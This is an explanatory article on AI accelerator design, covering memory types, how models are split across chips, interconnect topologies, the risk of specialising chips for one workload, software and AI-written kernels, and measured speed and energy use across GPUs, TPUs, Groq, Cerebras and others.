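Most AI chips keep weights and caches in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of ordinary memory dies (DRAM) stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. This allows a very wide connection, with 1,024 data pins per stack in the older versions and 2,048 in HBM4, the newest. A stack could deliver 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 and can now deliver about 2,000. Google switched from standard DRAM to HBM in TPU v2, which raised bandwidth thirtyfold, according to Jouppi and colleagues.

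SRAM is memory on the processor itself. It is much faster, but each bit takes up far more silicon, so a chip can't hold much of it. Groq and Cerebras built chips that hold the weights entirely in SRAM:

| Chip | Memory for weights | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB per second) | Time to read it all once | Chips needed for 70 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | HBM | 80 | 3.35 | 24 milliseconds | 1 |
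| Ironwood | HBM | 206 | 7.3 | 28 milliseconds | 1 |
| Rubin | HBM | 288 | 19.2 | 15 milliseconds | 1 |
| Groq, first generation | SRAM | 0.23 | 80 | 3 microseconds | 305 |
| Groq 3 | SRAM | 0.5 | 150 | 3 microseconds | 140 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | SRAM | 44 | 21,000 | 2 microseconds | 2 |

The SRAM chips can read their entire memory several thousand times faster than the HBM chips can, but a large model needs more of them. The counts in the last column cover the weights alone. Storing each weight in two bytes would double the Groq counts, and The Next Platform calculates that a 70-billion-weight model would then need four Cerebras wafers.

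Ma and Patterson, both at Google, think SRAM alone is not enough. They write that relying on it was plausible when Groq and Cerebras started a decade ago, but that language models soon became too large for it and both companies had to add external DRAM. That may be too harsh for mid-sized models, because Nvidia has since run Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, on a rack of 256 Groq 3 chips with a total of 128 gigabytes of SRAM.

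The argument is much stronger for the largest models. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, needs about 20 wafers to handle a context of a million tokens and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Twenty wafers hold 880 gigabytes, so the estimate must assume roughly half a byte per weight. Three Rubin GPUs could hold the weights at that precision.

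SRAM capacity is also growing slowly. The CS-4 of August 2026 doubles the bandwidth of the CS-3 by doubling the clock rate, but it uses the same wafer design and still has 44 gigabytes per wafer. The main on-chip memory of Google's training TPUs grew from 32 megabytes in 2017 to 128 in 2023, and Ironwood still has 128.

Google's new inference chip, TPU 8i, has 384 megabytes of SRAM and 288 gigabytes of HBM. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes this as "keeping a model's active working set entirely on-chip". But 384 megabytes holds only about 1,200 tokens of LLaMA 3 70B's cache, so for a large model the description can be true only if many chips divide the cache between them.

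### Dividing a model between chips

Operators can split a model across chips in several ways, each of which produces a different kind of traffic between the chips. One of these, expert parallelism, applies only to mixture-of-experts models, where some layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them.

| Scheme | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange |
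|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, usually twice per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Several complete layers | The output of one group of layers, which the next group needs |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens on their way to the experts and back |
| Data parallelism | A copy of the whole model | Corrections to the weights during training; nothing during inference |

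For a single user of an ordinary model, tensor parallelism can greatly reduce the time per token, because all the chips read their share of the weights at the same time. In a pipeline, the chips take turns, so one user's tokens come no faster.

Suppose an operator divides a 70-billion-weight model among eight H100s with tensor parallelism. Reading the weights takes 2.6 milliseconds per token instead of 20.9. But a model with 80 layers needs 160 exchanges between chips for every token. If each takes 5 microseconds, they add 0.8 milliseconds and lower the limit from 383 tokens per second to 293. With 64 H100s, reading takes only 0.33 milliseconds, but the exchanges still take at least 0.8. Using eight times as many chips therefore raises the limit only about threefold, to about 890 tokens per second.

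More link bandwidth would hardly help here. For one user of LLaMA 3 70B, each message contains 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes, which a link of 1 terabyte per second can carry in 16 nanoseconds. Nearly all of the 5 microseconds is a fixed delay from setting up the transfer and coordinating the chips. Ma and Patterson conclude that delay matters more than bandwidth for decode, whereas designers of training systems have concentrated on bandwidth because training messages are large.

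This problem is extreme for chips with SRAM. Together, 305 first-generation Groq chips could read 70 gigabytes in 3 microseconds, so almost all the remaining time would go to exchanges between chips. Groq 3's compiler reduces the fixed cost by scheduling every transfer, down to the clock cycle, before the program starts. The chips don't need to send requests and confirmations, and they can pass on results in 320-byte pieces while the rest of the calculation runs. Even so, the Gemma 4 system took about 290 microseconds per token, although it should be able to read all the weights in less than 2 microseconds.

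Golden and colleagues modelled the effect of traffic between chips for the first-generation Groq chip, with a 70-billion-weight model and a single text of 128,000 tokens. Groq offered one of the best combinations of decode speed and energy use when they ignored this traffic, but other platforms did better on both when they included it.

Cerebras avoids most of this traffic because each wafer can hold many complete layers. Its systems use pipeline parallelism, and a two-wafer pipeline needs only a couple of crossings between wafers per token. A crossing takes about 5 microseconds on the CS-3 and 3 on the CS-4, or 2 with a direct link. Xie and colleagues judge that this is still too slow to spread one layer's experts over several wafers, which leaves pipeline parallelism as the only workable scheme. A pipeline of 20 wafers needs at least 20 requests in progress to keep every wafer busy.

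Another option is to combine the two kinds of memory. The caches grow with the number of users and the length of their texts, while the weights stay the same size. NVIDIA therefore suggests running attention on Rubin GPUs, which keep the caches in HBM, and the feed-forward layers, which usually contain most of the weights, on Groq 3 chips. One drawback is that intermediate results have to travel between the racks repeatedly for every token. Xie and colleagues also point out that the operator of a mixed system fixes the ratio of the two kinds of chip when it orders them, whereas it could reassign a fleet of identical GPUs or TPUs as demand changes.

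### Nvidia's switches

Nvidia connects the 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack through NVLink, its own system of links and switches. Every GPU connects to the switches, so a message can reach any other GPU without passing through a third one. Converge Digest describes the network as non-blocking, so all the GPUs can send at full speed at the same time. The switches also do some of the arithmetic needed to combine results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

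This design suits mixture-of-experts models particularly well, since any token may need an expert on any chip. These models need very large batches. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 256 tokens gives each expert only eight on average, so the chip reads a lot of weights for very little arithmetic. An operator would need a batch of 8,192 to give each expert 256 tokens. Spreading the experts over 72 GPUs leaves more memory for the caches of the many users in a batch, and the switches keep the delay between GPUs short.

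The largest NVLink deployment of Nvidia's current GPUs connects 576 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. Rubin GPUs in different racks normally communicate over a slower network, which gives each GPU 0.45 terabytes per second, compared with 3 terabytes per second over NVLink. Programmers therefore try to keep tensor and expert parallelism inside a rack and use pipeline or data parallelism between racks.

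### Google's torus and optical switches

Ironwood chips pass messages to one another directly, without switches that read and route each message. Each chip links to six neighbours in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which the links at each edge wrap around to the opposite edge. A pod, the largest system Google builds this way, has up to 9,216 Ironwood chips and 1.77 petabytes of HBM, about 85 times as much as a Vera Rubin rack.

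The torus works well for training with data parallelism, in which the chips add up their corrections to the weights. They can do this around a ring, where each chip adds its own numbers to a block of data and passes it to the next chip, so all the traffic is between neighbours. The messages are large, and delay matters little. Google trained Gemini 2.5 with data parallelism across several pods in different data centres, and the system spent 93% of its time making useful progress.

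Traffic between distant chips is much harder for a torus to handle. Suppose every chip in a cube of 4 by 4 by 4 Ironwoods sends data to the other half of the cube. Only 32 links cross the middle, and the 32 chips on each side share them, so each chip gets 100 gigabytes per second. A Rubin GPU could send 1,500 gigabytes per second across its rack, 15 times as much. Ironwood's slower links account for a factor of 2.5 of that difference, and the torus for the other factor of 6. In a full pod, each chip's share drops to about 17 gigabytes per second.

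Google builds its pods from cubes of 64 chips and joins the cubes with optical circuit switches, which contain tiny mirrors that redirect beams of light from one fibre to another. Turning a mirror takes milliseconds, which is far too slow for routing individual messages, but it lets an operator choose which cubes form a torus for a particular job, even if they aren't next to each other.

The main benefit of optical switches is reliability. An Ironwood pod has 2,304 host computers, one for every four chips. If each host worked 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, all of them would be working at once only 10% of the time. With optical switches, the operator can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and keep 16 cubes as spares. The switches also speed up installation. A TPU v3 pod was unusable until all 1,024 chips and their cables were in place and tested, but since TPU v4, Google has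 been able to use each cube as soon as it is ready.

The eighth generation of TPUs uses a different network for each purpose. TPU 8t, the training chip, keeps the torus and extends it to 9,600 chips. TPU 8i, which is mainly for inference, has a new layout called Boardfly, in which four chips form a board, eight boards form a group, and every group has direct links to all the others through optical switches. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, compare the longest route in a system of 1,024 chips. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16, a message can go either way around each ring, so it never has to travel more than halfway:

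$$\frac{8}{2} + \frac{8}{2} + \frac{16}{2} = 16 \text{ hops}$$

The longest route in Boardfly is 7 hops. Gupta and Mugazambi say this cuts delays by up to half when communication is heavy, and they name mixture-of-experts models as a main reason for the change.

### Limits that both kinds of chip share

HBM limits GPUs as much as it does TPUs. Nvidia wanted 22 terabytes per second for Rubin, but SemiAnalysis reported that memory suppliers were struggling to reach that speed, and it expected the first chips to run closer to 20. Nvidia's current figure is 19.2, which lowers the single-user limit in the 70-billion-weight example from 314 tokens per second to 274, and a better matrix unit would not recover any of that loss.

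A firm that designs its own accelerator with HBM depends on the same few memory makers. Ma and Patterson calculate that HBM's price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while that of standard DDR4 memory fell by nearly half between 2022 and 2025. Prices of all kinds of memory then jumped in 2026. Ma and Patterson propose stacking flash memory as HBM stacks DRAM, which could give about ten times the capacity. But flash wears out with repeated writing, so it could store weights but not the constantly changing caches. Both GPUs and dedicated accelerators could use it.

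Nvidia is also letting designers of custom chips use some of its technology. They can connect their accelerators with NVLink, and Nvidia has announced that Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, will be its first partner on a custom form of HBM.

A chip designed for a single purpose can have a better balance between memory and arithmetic. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that TPU 8i, the inference chip, has eight stacks of HBM and TPU 8t has six. TPU 8t nevertheless has more arithmetic. With 4-bit weights and no cache, TPU 8i reaches the corner of its roofline at a batch size of 294, compared with 483 for TPU 8t and 456 for Rubin. On TPU 8i, Google gave up some peak arithmetic that decode would rarely have used.

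## Flexibility, software and changing models

Google could give up some of TPU 8i's peak arithmetic because it expected a lot of demand for decode. It had to make that forecast early, and writes that it anticipated the growth of inference "several years ago". Chip designers choose a chip's circuits two to three years before data centres install it, and researchers may change their models in the meantime. Constellation Research's *Meta launches new set of AI chips* quotes Meta, which designs its own MTIA accelerators, as warning that workloads "may have shifted substantially" by the time the hardware reaches production. A more flexible chip is safer but uses more silicon and energy.

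### A formula for workload risk

Suppose a firm has work that would take its GPUs 100 hours. Let $f$ be the share of those hours that goes to work a new dedicated chip suits, and let $s$ be the chip's speed-up on that work. The rest takes $d$ times as long on the new chip as on the GPUs. Then

$$\text{share of time saved} = f\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)-(1-f)(d-1)$$

The first term is the gain on work that fits the hardware, and the second is the loss on all other work. The formula extends Amdahl's law, a 1967 result from the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Under that law, speeding up one part of a program helps only in proportion to the time the program spends on that part.

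Take a chip that is 3 times as fast as a GPU on suitable work and 4 times as slow on the rest:

| Share of work that fits | Hours on work that fits | Hours on the rest | Total hours (GPU: 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| 95% | 32 | 20 | 52 |
| 90% | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 80% | 27 | 80 | 107 |

The chip breaks even if 82% of the work fits it. A designer can't know this share in advance but can average over the possible outcomes. With a 70% chance that 95% of the work will fit and a 30% chance that only 70% will, the expected share is 87.5% and the expected time is 79 hours.

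Raising the speed-up from 3 to 10 lowers the break-even share only to 77%, whereas keeping the speed-up at 3 and halving the slowdown on the rest of the work, from 4 to 2, lowers it to 60%. So a designer who is unsure about future models should probably care more about tolerable performance on unexpected work than about peak speed.

The dedicated chip has to be compared with the GPU on sale when the chip arrives. If GPUs double in speed during the chip's development, a new GPU does the work in 50 hours, which is faster than the dedicated chip's 52 hours at a 95% fit.

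An owner can also send unsuitable work to GPUs, which avoids the slowdown but may leave dedicated chips idle. If a firm buys enough dedicated chips for 95% of its work and only 60% turns out to suit them, 37% of those chips will be idle.

### Ten years of changing work at Google

Google's TPUs provide the longest record of how a dedicated design handles new models. In 2016, simple layered networks made up 61% of the TPU workload, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Google used them mainly for recommendations, such as choosing ads and videos. Transformers were published in December 2017. They made up 21% of the workload 15 months later, 60% by 2022 and 74% in 2026. Recurrent networks, which process a text one step at a time, have almost disappeared.

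The 2016 figure comes from the first TPU, which only did inference, while the 2026 figure covers Google's internal work on training TPUs, so some of the shift may reflect the difference between inference and training. But the shift is far too large for that to explain all of it, and a chip designed specifically for the networks of 2016 would have lost most of its workload within a few years.

Google put TPU v2 into service in May 2017, before the Transformer paper came out, and the chip's block diagram still describes every training TPU up to Ironwood.

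### Why the design lasted

The main reason is that Google specialised the chip for matrix multiplication, an operation that all these networks share. It accounts for most of the arithmetic in both recurrent networks and Transformers, despite their very different designs. In the formula, $f$ stayed high as the models changed because the chip's matrix units could handle most of the arithmetic in each new one.

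The remaining steps vary more between networks, and TPU v2 runs them on a programmable vector unit that can process 1,024 numbers at once. A Transformer, for example, must convert its attention scores into proportions that add up to one. Google's designers hadn't planned for Transformers, but the vector unit could do this. The designers have since made the unit more general. Each of the unit's 128 lanes in TPU v2 had two arithmetic circuits, which could each do only some operations. In later chips, each lane has four circuits that can do all of them.

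Google could also change the instructions between TPU generations because it recompiles its programs for each new TPU. CPU makers, by contrast, have to keep old instructions because customers expect old programs to run without recompiling. Ironwood's instructions are over 50% longer than TPU v2's in order to control the extra matrix units.

The SparseCore, a small core that looks up scattered entries in large tables, turned out to have a use that Google hadn't planned. Google built it for recommendation models, which store a list of numbers for each user, video or product. These tables are often too big for one chip, so scoring a video means fetching a few rows from the memories of many chips. Matrix units don't help with this, so each SparseCore has its own circuits for fetching data, a small programmable processor to combine it, and circuits to write the results back.

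Training a Transformer on thousands of chips involves similar fetching, adding and storing when the chips combine their corrections to the weights. As recommendation models shrank to about a quarter of the workload in 2022, Google began using SparseCores for this communication so that the main cores could keep multiplying. Meta (2026) explains in its account of MTIA 300 that communication on GPUs competes with training for the same resources. To address this, Meta put 12 network interfaces inside MTIA 300's package.

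Google could reuse the SparseCore because it was programmable. The bet was also cheap, because SparseCores are so small.

This is encouraging for dedicated chips, but Google is an unusually favourable case. It designs both the chips and many of the models that run on them, so its researchers had good reason to prefer models that ran well on TPUs. Jouppi and colleagues note that not all accelerators have lasted like this.

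### Machines built for other models

Some designers built AI hardware for an approach that proved less successful than neural networks. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on systems that reasoned with explicit logical rules. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) lists two machines from this period whose designers favoured logic programming: the Connection Machine of 1985 and the computer of Japan's Fifth Generation project. Hooker argues that both suited neural networks poorly. Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, eventually went bankrupt.

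The bankruptcy followed the end of funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, so it is not a clear example of workload risk. Lack of money also ended work on chips that did suit neural networks. A promising analog neural-network chip from 1991 was short-lived because each new version required expensive custom silicon and there was no consumer market to pay for it. Its designers had correctly predicted which models would be used, but they were about two decades early.

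Meta's recent experience is milder. Its early MTIA chips ran inference for ranking and recommendation, but generative AI then became a much bigger part of what the company needed, and that work required different hardware. The early chips remained useful because Meta still ranks a lot of posts and ads, and the company has deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips.

Meta now hedges by designing a new chip roughly every six months, according to Techzine. It builds them from chiplets, small dies that it can replace separately, so it doesn't have to redesign the whole system each time. It has also agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs and still relies heavily on Nvidia's.

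### The hardware lottery

Models also change to suit chips. Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the CPUs of the time were too slow at matrix multiplication to train networks with many layers. Researchers later found that GPUs were good at this kind of calculation. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

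The same chips can hold back ideas that need a different kind of arithmetic. Capsule networks, proposed in 2017, were meant to make image recognition better at handling rotated objects. They include routing steps that don't map well onto big matrix multiplications. Hooker cites work by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found that capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Researchers working on them could therefore try fewer versions than those working on ordinary networks, and had less chance of finding a good one.

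*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and improves it over several steps. If chips are built around Transformers, researchers may neglect such methods even if they would be better in the long run.

Chips have also influenced the Transformer's design. Some models shrink the cache by sharing keys and values between attention heads. DeepSeek's models compress the keys and values, which makes the cache roughly a tenth of its size in the original design. Patel and Singh say hardware drove these changes, because a smaller cache makes decode faster on chips with limited memory bandwidth.

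This protects incumbents. If researchers mostly pursue ideas that run well on GPUs, then most future work will suit GPUs, and Nvidia's designers can predict what their chips will need to run more easily than a start-up with an unusual chip can. The hardware lottery also favours other chips built for large matrix multiplications, such as TPUs, because models that rely on these operations will usually suit them too.

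It is uncertain how strong the effect is. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and capsule networks may simply not have been a very good idea.

### CUDA, XLA and the layers between model and chip

Nvidia's more specific protection is its software. A researcher usually writes a model in a framework such as PyTorch, with commands like "multiply these matrices". Several layers of software then turn those commands into instructions for a particular chip:

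| Layer | What it does | On Nvidia's GPUs | On Google's TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Lets a researcher describe the model | PyTorch, JAX | JAX, PyTorch |
| Compiler | Combines and schedules the operations | torch.compile, XLA | XLA |
| Kernels | Carry out individual operations | Nvidia's libraries; custom kernels in CUDA or Triton | Kernels generated by XLA; custom kernels in Pallas |

CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, includes a version of C++ and many libraries. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *When To Expect Domain-Specific AI Chips* says Nvidia's cores are fairly generic and the libraries adapt them to particular fields, such as biology. Nvidia can therefore often support a new use by writing software instead of designing a new chip.

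XLA is Google's compiler. One of its main optimizations is fusion, which merges several operations into a single kernel. Suppose a layer outputs 100 million numbers of two bytes each. One kernel adds a constant to every number, and another replaces negative numbers with zero. Each kernel reads 200 megabytes and writes 200 megabytes, so the two together take about 0.24 milliseconds on an H100. A fused kernel reads and writes the numbers only once, so it takes half as long.

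Moving to another chip is getting easier at the top of this software stack. Google has released TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch models on TPUs, and according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, developers won't have to learn a TPU-specific interface. Gupta and Mugazambi say code written for Ironwood should also run on eighth-generation TPUs because XLA handles the new network layout.

Kernels are harder to move, because a fast kernel depends on details such as the size of the matrix units and the amount of on-chip memory. *JAXBench* (2026), a set of tests for TPU kernels, notes that engineers have to write new kernels for each new model architecture, number format and hardware revision. SemiAnalysis reports that popular open-weight models needed a lot of this work on TPUs, including new kernels for attention and for routing tokens to experts, but it expects Google's software for outside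 customers to mature quickly. Google's own teams have less of this problem because they can tune their models for a new TPU before its release.

A single missing kernel can cancel out a chip's advantage. If an operation takes 2% of a job's time on a GPU and the new chip runs it 50 times more slowly, that operation alone will take as long as the whole job took on the GPU. The newest chips are the most likely to have missing kernels.

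### Kernels written by AI

Language models can now write many of these kernels. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, tested several models on 56 single operations for Nvidia's A100 GPU. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91% of them. It beat the fastest existing version on 22 of the 56, with a median speed-up of 1.235×. The best open-weight model got 30% right.

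Their next step was to measure how much these kernels would speed up a complete model, which is Amdahl's law again. When a 70-billion-weight Transformer runs on GPUs, 86% of the time goes to matrix multiplication and attention kernels that experts have already tuned heavily. Operations that Agarwal and colleagues thought AI could improve took up only 9% of the time, or 17% in a smaller model. If AI improves 39% of those operations by the median amount, the saving is

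$$0.09 \times 0.39 \times \left(1-\frac{1}{1.235}\right) \approx 0.7\%$$

and about 1.3% in the smaller model. (The paper's table gives 1.3% and 2.5%, but it seems to have applied results from recommendation kernels to Transformers. Its abstract gives roughly 1%, which fits the lower numbers.) The projected saving for a recommendation model was much larger, at 8.6%, because 58% of its time went to operations with room for improvement.

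These estimates assume that nobody can improve on the expert kernels, but that may be wrong. Making those kernels 5% faster would save about 4% of the larger Transformer's time, several times more than all the other improvements together.

The study also concerns Nvidia's GPUs, which have the best kernels of any AI chip. A competitor has much more to gain from better kernels. If a new chip's matrix kernels take up 86% of the running time and run at half the speed the hardware allows, bringing them to full speed would cut the total time by 43%. Even kernels of ordinary quality would be valuable to such a company, as long as they were correct.

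Evidence on other chips is less developed, but researchers have started to collect it. *KernelGenBench* (2026) tests kernels in Triton, a language simpler than CUDA, on six hardware platforms. *KForge* (2026) generates kernels for four accelerators and measures their effect on complete models. *JAXBench* compares AI-written TPU kernels with hand-tuned ones on 50 workloads. It criticises an earlier test for using a TPU v2 and problems too small to fill the matrix unit, so good results on that test would have been weak evidence of production performance.

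The programming language also matters. When Agarwal and colleagues asked the same small open-weight model for kernels, 11% of those in Triton worked on the first attempt, but none of those in CUDA did. Most of the CUDA failures were compilation errors in the surrounding code. A chipmaker with a simple, well-documented kernel language might therefore get more help from AI than one with a complicated language.

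Checking the kernels still takes significant work. One kernel in the study appeared to be 283 times faster than the original, but it had filled in only 0.3% of the output. It passed the standard correctness test because the right answers were so close to zero that an output of all zeros would have passed. A firm moving a production model to a new chip would need much stricter tests.

AI has probably already reduced the work needed to get a model running on an unfamiliar chip, but it is far less clear how much it has helped engineers match Nvidia's best kernels.

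### How narrow to go

Google has cautiously specialized its eighth-generation chips, with TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. TPU 8t has 25% more peak 4-bit arithmetic than TPU 8i, while TPU 8i has 32% more memory bandwidth. TPU 8t keeps the SparseCore, but in TPU 8i Google replaced the four SparseCores with a Collectives Acceleration Engine, a circuit that combines results from different cores. Gupta and Mugazambi say that it cuts the on-chip delay for these operations by a factor of five.

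Both chips can still do both jobs. If Google has too many training chips and uses some for decode, memory-limited work will take about 1.3 times as long as on TPU 8i. Arithmetic-limited training would take about 1.25 times as long on TPU 8i as on TPU 8t. Both slowdowns are small compared with the fourfold slowdown in the example above. Very large training runs would slow down more on TPU 8i, because its pods are much smaller.

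Google reports that TPU 8t delivers up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar as Ironwood. Some of that improvement must come from 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks, so it is difficult to say how much Google gains from the split.

In November, Google announced two more systems (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*): TPU 8tx, mainly for confidential inference, and TPU 8i Max, which doubles TPU 8i's arithmetic and memory bandwidth. Vahdat also says that TPUs now have nearly 100 customers. That should make narrow chips less risky for Google, because it can offer customers a chip that no longer suits its own models. Google Cloud's product page still listed all four systems as "coming soon" in November.

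Start-ups such as Etched are making a riskier bet by designing chips only for Transformers. At a company with Google's mix of work, such a chip could do at most 74% of the work, which is below the 82% break-even share in the earlier example, and the company would need other chips for the rest. A firm that only serves language models could use it for nearly everything, as long as those models remain Transformers. But some recent models replace ordinary attention in some layers with gated delta networks, and SemiAnalysis describes TPU kernels for these networks. A chip with circuits only for ordinary attention would run those layers poorly.

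Taalas, a Toronto start-up, specializes its chips completely by building a single model's weights into the transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Its first test chip, HC1, runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) gives its speed as 16,960 tokens per second, about 48 times that of Nvidia's GPUs. The lead over the newest GPU, Rubin, would be smaller. With one-byte weights, Rubin's memory bandwidth would allow up to 2,400 tokens per second for one user, about a seventh of HC1's speed.

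The owner of a chip built for one model can add a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour, but any bigger change requires a new chip. The chip's value therefore depends on how long people keep using the model. If a firm uses a model for the first 12 months after its release and the chips arrive 6 months in, the firm can use them for only half of that time, however fast they are. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and Taalas unveiled HC1, its chip for that model, 19 months later, in February 2026.

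Taalas is trying to shorten that delay. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* reports that the company has a two-month design cycle from model to silicon, which would make the bet much safer if manufacturing were also quick. In August 2026 AMD (2026) agreed to buy Taalas and said it would combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs. An operator could then run a stable, heavily used model on Taalas chips and keep the GPUs for models that are still changing.

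## Measured speed and energy

Most of the comparisons so far use peak figures or calculated limits, which assume perfect software. Measurements of complete systems are scarcer, and many come from the company that makes the chip. Dedicated accelerators tend to be furthest ahead when a system serves only a few users at once, while results with many users are mixed.

Testers usually report two quantities. Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that each user receives. Throughput per megawatt is the number of tokens per second that the whole system produces per megawatt of power. A watt is a joule per second, so 100,000 tokens per second per megawatt equals 10 joules per token. A larger batch usually raises throughput per megawatt and lowers interactivity. Each chip's results therefore form a curve, and the curves of two chips can cross, so the chip with the higher throughput per megawatt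 at one level of interactivity may have the lower throughput at another.

### Eight platforms running Llama

Golden and colleagues, from Harvard and Meta, ran Meta's Llama models on three GPUs and five dedicated accelerators. The GPUs were Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300X. The accelerators were the Cerebras CS-3, SambaNova's SN40L, the first-generation Groq chip, Intel's Gaudi 1 and Google's TPU v5e.

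To measure the hardware directly, the team got access to a CS-3 and a rack of 72 Groq chips, and used Gaudis in Amazon's cloud and TPUs in Google's. But it had to time Llama 3.1 8B on Groq and SambaNova chips through online services, which may add their own delays, and users can't see how many chips are working on a request.

With a small batch, three of the accelerators ran this 8-billion-weight model much faster than the H100:

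| Platform | Time per token, relative to H100 | Speed relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-3 | 23% | 4.4 times |
| Groq, first generation | 30% | 3.3 times |
| SambaNova SN40L | 49% | 2.1 times |

These leads are far smaller than the difference in memory speed. The CS-3 can read its memory about 6,000 times as fast as an H100. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 16 gigabytes, which one H100 takes 4.8 milliseconds to read. If the team used a single H100, the CS-3 took at least 1.1 milliseconds per token, over a thousand times as long as it needs to read the weights. It must have spent nearly all of that time on other things, such as moving results across the wafer and waiting for one layer to finish before starting the next.

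Groq's lead over the H100 also shrinks when the test covers a whole model. On single operations, Groq was 14 times as fast at matrix multiplication and 300 times as fast at taking reciprocal square roots, which networks use to rescale a layer's output. Such small operations finish almost immediately, so the H100 probably spent much of its time starting the kernel.

Golden and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of hardware and software. When they switched off the main software optimisations on the H100, each token took up to 2.14 times as long. Thirteen versions of Groq's software, released over six months, made no significant difference to its speed. They conclude that hardware explains most of the gap between the platforms. That is plausible for Cerebras and Groq, but SambaNova's lead is no bigger than the effect of the H100's optimisations.

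The study has only calculated results for large batches, which an operator with thousands of users needs. The team couldn't vary the batch size on its CS-3 or Groq rack, so it modelled the effect from the chips' specifications. For Llama 3.1 70B with a 128,000-token text, the CS-3 offered the best combination of speed and energy at small batch sizes, but the H100, MI300X, TPU and SambaNova chip overtook it as the batch grew. With the 405-billion-weight version of Llama, the H100 and MI300X were already competitive at a batch size of 1.

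### Idle power

The team's power readings show another reason to keep dedicated chips busy:

| Platform | Idle power, share of TDP | Power during decode, share of TDP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and H100 | 20% | 50–60% |
| AMD MI300X | 20% | 80% |
| Gaudi 1 | 30% | 45–60% |
| SambaNova (the older SN30) | 40% | 75% |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 80% | 100% |

A CS-3 that is waiting for work uses almost as much power as one that is producing tokens. If a system is busy for a share $u$ of the time and produces $R$ tokens per second while busy, then

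$$\text{energy per token} = \frac{u\,P_{\text{busy}} + (1-u)\,P_{\text{idle}}}{u\,R}$$

Golden and colleagues found that the CS-3 used the same energy per token as a cluster of 32 H100s when the CS-3 was busy 34% of the time (its duty cycle). By the formula, the CS-3 then uses 2.6 times as much energy per token as it does at full load. An H100 that is busy 34% of the time uses only 1.7 times as much as it does at full load.

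The CS-3's advantage at full load therefore depends on how busy the GPUs were in the comparison. If they were always busy, a fully loaded CS-3 uses 2.6 times less energy per token than they do. If they were also busy only 34% of the time, its advantage at full load is about 1.5 times. Either saving is useful, but a service whose traffic drops sharply at night could lose much of it.

### Getting the models to run

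Golden and colleagues found that getting the models to run was the hardest part of the project. Compiling a language model for Groq could take more than 75 minutes, and the time grew in proportion to the number of chips. In the worst case, compilation took 5,000 times as long on a dedicated accelerator as on a GPU. Such delays matter little to a firm that serves the same model for months, but they would be a serious obstacle for researchers who change their models several times a day.

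PyTorch has more than 3,000 operators, the basic commands researchers use to build models. SambaNova's and Groq's software supported only a few hundred each, and Groq's lacked the standard attention operator. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half because of coordination and compiler problems. The racks could still run only the versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand. The TPU and Gaudi had the most mature software after the GPUs.

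The study came out in April 2026, but the platforms it covers are mostly old. The H100 dates from 2022, and the team used Gaudi 1 because Amazon's cloud offered no newer version. The TPU v5e has only about a ninth of Ironwood's memory bandwidth. The rankings therefore can't be used to compare the speed of newer chips such as Groq 3 and Rubin. The software findings may also be out of date, now that language models can write kernels.

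### Two smaller studies

Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Ultra is an inference card that draws relatively little power. *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters* (Sada, Tatineni and colleagues, 2025) compared it with several GPUs on 15 open models, and it produced more tokens per joule on 12 of them. It produced 37 tokens per joule with Llama 3.1 8B, against 17 for an A100, but 13 with Llama 3.3 70B, against 17 for an H200.

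Something other than the chips probably limited many of these tests, perhaps the software that handed out the requests. A chip running at its limit should be much faster with a small model than with a large one, but the H200 served the 70-billion-weight model at about 5,400 tokens per second and the 8-billion-weight one at only 3,100. The A100 was no faster with GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, than with Llama 3.1 8B. The energy figures for small models may therefore mainly reflect how much power the chips draw when they are partly idle.

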